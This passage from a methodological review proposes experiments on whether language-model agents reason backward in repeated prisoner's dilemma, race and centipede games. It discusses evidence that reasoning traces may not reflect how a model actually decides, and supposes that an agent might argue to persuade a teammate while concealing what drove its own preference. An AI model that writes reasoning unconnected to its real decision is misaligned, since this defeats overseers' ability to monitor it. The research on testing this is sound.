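Asking an agent when it plans to defect may lead it to consider round 10 when it otherwise would not have. To avoid this, a separate copy with the same record could answer the question while the original plays without seeing it. If the copy's answer often differs from what the original does, the stated plan is a poor guide to the agent's play.

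### Race games

A player who understands backward induction may still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, out of kindness or doubt about the partner. A race game largely removes both motives, because one player wins everything and the right move doesn't depend on what the opponent is thinking.

In the simplest version, two players take turns moving one piece forward by 1, 2 or 3 squares, and whoever reaches square 15 wins. A player who lands on 11 will win, because the opponent can reach only 12, 13 or 14. The players are therefore racing to 11 and, by the same reasoning, to 7 and 3 before that.

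*Experience and abstract reasoning in learning backward induction* (2012) analysed 20 games played by each of 72 people. Nobody missed a chance to land on 15. Players made more mistakes at 7 than at 11, and the most at 3. They stopped making mistakes at 11 first, then at 7, then at 3. Average thinking time peaked in the same order, in the first game for players stuck on 11, the fourth for those stuck on 7 and the fifth for those stuck on 3.

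People learned the solution one step at a time from the end, in a game where they didn't need to find out how others would play. This is the best reason to treat a gradual fall in τ as possible evidence of recursion. Someone who has grasped the last step may not see at once that it can be repeated.

Trial and error could produce the same order, because a mistake at square 11 loses the game almost immediately, while a mistake at 3 has no visible effect until much later. To find out what the players had learned, the researchers gave 52 of them a race to 17 with moves of 1 to 4 squares. The squares to land on were now 2, 7 and 12, so memorising the squares from the first game would not help. The players made fewer mistakes than in the first game, so part of what they had learned carried over. But only 20 of them made no mistakes, and the researchers concluded that most had probably not worked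 out the full solution.

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) had 206 tournament chess players play two race games. Players took turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reached 100 won. When they could add 1 to 9, the totals to aim for were 10, 20, 30 and so on. In 57 percent of pairs, one player reached 10 and made no mistake from then on. When they could add 1 to 10, the totals to aim for were 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and in only 13 percent of pairs, one player started at 1 and made no mistake after that. The reasoning is the same in both games, but round numbers make the pattern much easier to spot.

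Race games may appear in language models' training data, so experiments would need versions whose answer is hard to recall or guess. One possibility is a race to 30 in which players may add only 1, 3 or 4. Working backward gives 28, 23, 21, 16, 14, 9, 7 and 2 as the totals to aim for. A model that relies on the familiar rule of evenly spaced totals would get these totals wrong.

The same chess players also played a centipede game, in which each player in turn can stop or pass. Fifteen had played both race games without a mistake. Those who moved first had ten chances between them to stop immediately, which is the backward-induction choice, and never did. Two of the fifteen reached the final turn and passed, even though passing cost them $64 and there were no later moves to predict. Levitt and colleagues found no systematic relationship between skill in the race games and stopping early.

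They also note that a player in the race game has to think back only through their own moves, because the winning reply works whatever the opponent does. So the game tests whether a player can calculate backward, but not whether they can predict another person's choice.

A race game could still show whether thirty episodes of the prisoner's dilemma had taught an agent a general skill. The experimenter would give the game to two copies of the agent, one with the full record of those episodes and one with an equally long record of an unrelated task. If τ had fallen to 8 but the two copies did equally well in the race game, the agent probably hadn't learned to reason backward in general.

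Playing one game first may also worsen play in the next. Among pairs of chess players who played the race games first, 20 percent solved the 1-to-10 version from the opening move, compared with 6 percent of those who started with the centipede game. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the centipede game had put players in a cooperative frame of mind, though the players may just have been tired.

### What players look up and what they discuss

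Experimenters can also observe how players collect the information they need. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, had people bargain for up to three rounds over a shrinking amount of money. A computer hid the amounts until the player chose to look at them, and recorded each look. In *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, which reports earlier work with this method, the amounts were $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25.

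In round 3, the person making the offer can keep practically all of the $1.25. The other player therefore must offer about $1.25 in round 2 for it to be accepted, and keeps the other $1.25. So an offer of $1.25 is enough for acceptance in round 1. Working this out requires knowing the round 3 amount first, but according to the records, people looked only a limited way ahead.

In the working-paper version, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998) reported that players offered an average of $2.11 to other people and $1.84 to a computer that they knew would follow backward induction. After players were taught the method, the average offer to the computer was $1.22. Replacing the person with a computer therefore lowered offers by 27 cents, and teaching the method lowered them by another 62 cents. This suggests that most of the gap between people's offers and the theory's prediction came from players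 not doing the calculation, and a smaller part came from fairness.

Players trained in backward induction still adjusted to their opponents instead of always following its conclusion. When they bargained with untrained players, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11.

A similar experiment with a language model could hide the payoffs for each round behind a tool that reveals one round at a time. The payoffs would have to differ between rounds, or one look-up would reveal them all. An agent that defects in round 9 without looking up round 10 can't have reasoned backward from that round's payoffs. The order of the look-ups is less informative, since a model might open all ten rounds from first to last and then work backward. Deducting a point for each look-up would discourage this.

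Discussions between teammates are another source of evidence. In the team experiment by Kagel and McGee, the messages showed that players were only trying to defect one round before their opponents. The resulting fall in τ could have been mistaken for deeper reasoning if only the choices had been available. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2023) also found that the strategies teams discussed differed from those that a standard statistical method inferred from their choices. A threshold may therefore fit the data well even if no player planned to use it.

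Two language-model agents could also share one side of a game and agree on each move in writing. Each agent would have to use its messages to convince the other. But an agent may choose the argument most likely to persuade its teammate, even if something else produced its own preference.

### Choice probabilities in the centipede game

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) measured how likely eight language models were to stop at each turn of a six-turn centipede game. They asked about each turn in a separate prompt, which said that both players had passed so far, and calculated the probability of stopping from the model's probabilities for its first word. Like asking for a full plan, this method gives a value even for turns that the model would rarely reach in play.

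The first player could take 30 points and leave 10 for the other. If the first player passed, the second could take 60 and leave 20. The amounts kept growing until the sixth turn, when the second player could take 180. If the second player passed on that turn, both got nothing in one version and split the points equally in the other. In both versions, backward induction leads the first player to take the points on the first turn.

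GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B stopped with near certainty at most turns. GPT-5.4 did so from the third turn on. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn of the equal-split version, including the sixth, where stopping would have earned it more and there was nothing left to predict.

A player can end up stopping at every turn by looking only one turn ahead, without complete backward induction. At the first turn, taking 30 is better than passing and getting 20 if the other player stops next. At the second, 60 is better than 30, and stopping is also better by this comparison at every later turn. The models also had their reasoning switched off, so they could not write out the six steps.

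Another reason for doubt is that two of the three models that seemed closest to backward induction, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B, may not have understood the game. They were among three models that passed a comprehension test on the rules less than 23 percent of the time, while most of the others passed more than 97 percent of the time.

Most models played much the same way in both versions, whereas people responded to the different endings. The models' behaviour fits backward induction, which predicts the same play for both endings, but it would also fit a model that ignored the ending.

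A third ending could separate these explanations. If each player got 200 points when everyone passed, the second player would earn more by passing at the sixth turn than by taking 180. Knowing this, the first player should pass at the fifth turn, and so on back to the start. Backward induction would then lead to passing at the first turn, while the comparison with the next turn would still lead to stopping. Only a model that considered the final payoff would change its opening move.

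The stopping probabilities also depend on preferences. Saponara and colleagues found that models generally became less likely to stop when the prompt described a player who cared more about others. The same kind of change would also alter τ in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the model's ability to reason backward stayed the same.

### What a reasoning trace would have to contain

A reasoning trace can show which argument a model wrote down before choosing. But many sentences that sound strategic are evidence of something other than recursive reasoning, as these invented examples show.

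| Sentence in the trace | What it supports |
|---|---|
| "This is the last round, so my partner can't punish me." | Last-round defection |
| "Most partners defected in round 9, so I'll defect in round 8." | Best response to experience |
| "By backward induction, both players should always defect." | Recall of the textbook answer |
| "My partner will defect in round 10 whatever I do now, because it earns more, so cooperating in round 9 gains me nothing." | The second step of recursion |

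The last sentence derives the partner's future choice from the partner's payoffs, then uses it to decide what to do in an earlier round. Evidence for a third step would need the same reasoning again, with the conclusion about round 9 given as a reason for the choice in round 8. The model's actual choice would also have to match the argument.

How often a model mentions the end of the game is much weaker evidence. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) counted such mentions in games that ended at random. An OpenAI model mentioned the time horizon in 558 of the sampled explanations and cooperated in 508 of those cases, or 91 percent. Thinking about the future can be a reason to cooperate, so a rise in such mentions would not by itself explain earlier defection.

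Even a complete argument in the trace might have little to do with how the model reached its choice. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports that earlier studies, including one by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), found that reasoning models often settle on an answer early in the trace and that the rest of the text has little effect on it.

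Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed programs. The prompt gave a 70 percent chance that the game would continue after each round, so the model did not know which round would be last. The researchers cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence and asked the model which program it was facing and what it would choose.

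The model's choice typically became final only after 98 percent of the reasoning trace. Its belief about the partner settled earlier, 40 percent of the way through when the partner always cooperated. The written reasoning seemed to affect the decision in this setting, but it didn't always improve it. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the model's last move, the probability of the best choice fell from 71 percent before the reasoning to 35 percent after it.

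One game shows how easily τ can mislead. Against a program that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. Its τ was 8, and its choices fit a threshold strategy perfectly. But the model didn't know when the game would end, and defecting against such a partner is the best choice in every round. In a later round of a game against the same program, the model first became sure that the partner would always cooperate, then decided to defect within about five sentences.

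### Representations inside the model

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that the model didn't write down. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is disposed to produce later. In one round against tit-for-tat, words related to exploitation appeared in this readout 605 tokens (short pieces of text) before the trace mentioned the idea. Across the games, most of the concept groups they tracked usually appeared in the readout without appearing in that round's text.

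A trace that doesn't mention round 10 therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored it. But finding the word "last", whether in a readout of the model's internal representations or in the written trace, wouldn't show that the model had used the last round to decide an earlier one. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the internal representations as guiding the decision without being its only cause, and they did not remove a concept to see whether the choice changed. They also studied only one moderately sized model, against partners that never adapted.

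Their method could test whether an agent reasons backward in a ten-round game of known length. After each sentence of the agent's reasoning trace in round 9, the experimenter would ask it what its partner will do in round 10 and what it will choose in round 9. If the agent reasons backward, its prediction for round 10 should stop changing before its choice for round 9 does.

Suppose the agent has written that its partner will defect in round 10 whatever happens. The experimenter could then edit the trace to say that the partner will cooperate in round 10 if the agent cooperates in round 9. Cooperating in round 9 and defecting in round 10 would then earn 8 points, compared with 6 for defecting in both. An agent that uses the prediction should switch to cooperation in round 9, while one that wrote the argument only to justify its choice should still defect.

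An agent that had only counted past defections would also respond to this edit, since it too relies on a prediction about round 10. To find the source of that prediction, the experimenter could keep the record and change only the payoffs for round 10, so that cooperating there earns more whatever the other player does. An agent that works out its partner's choice from the payoffs should expect cooperation in round 10 before playing any games under the new rules, while one that learned from the record that partners defect in round 10 should keep expecting defection until it sees them cooperate.
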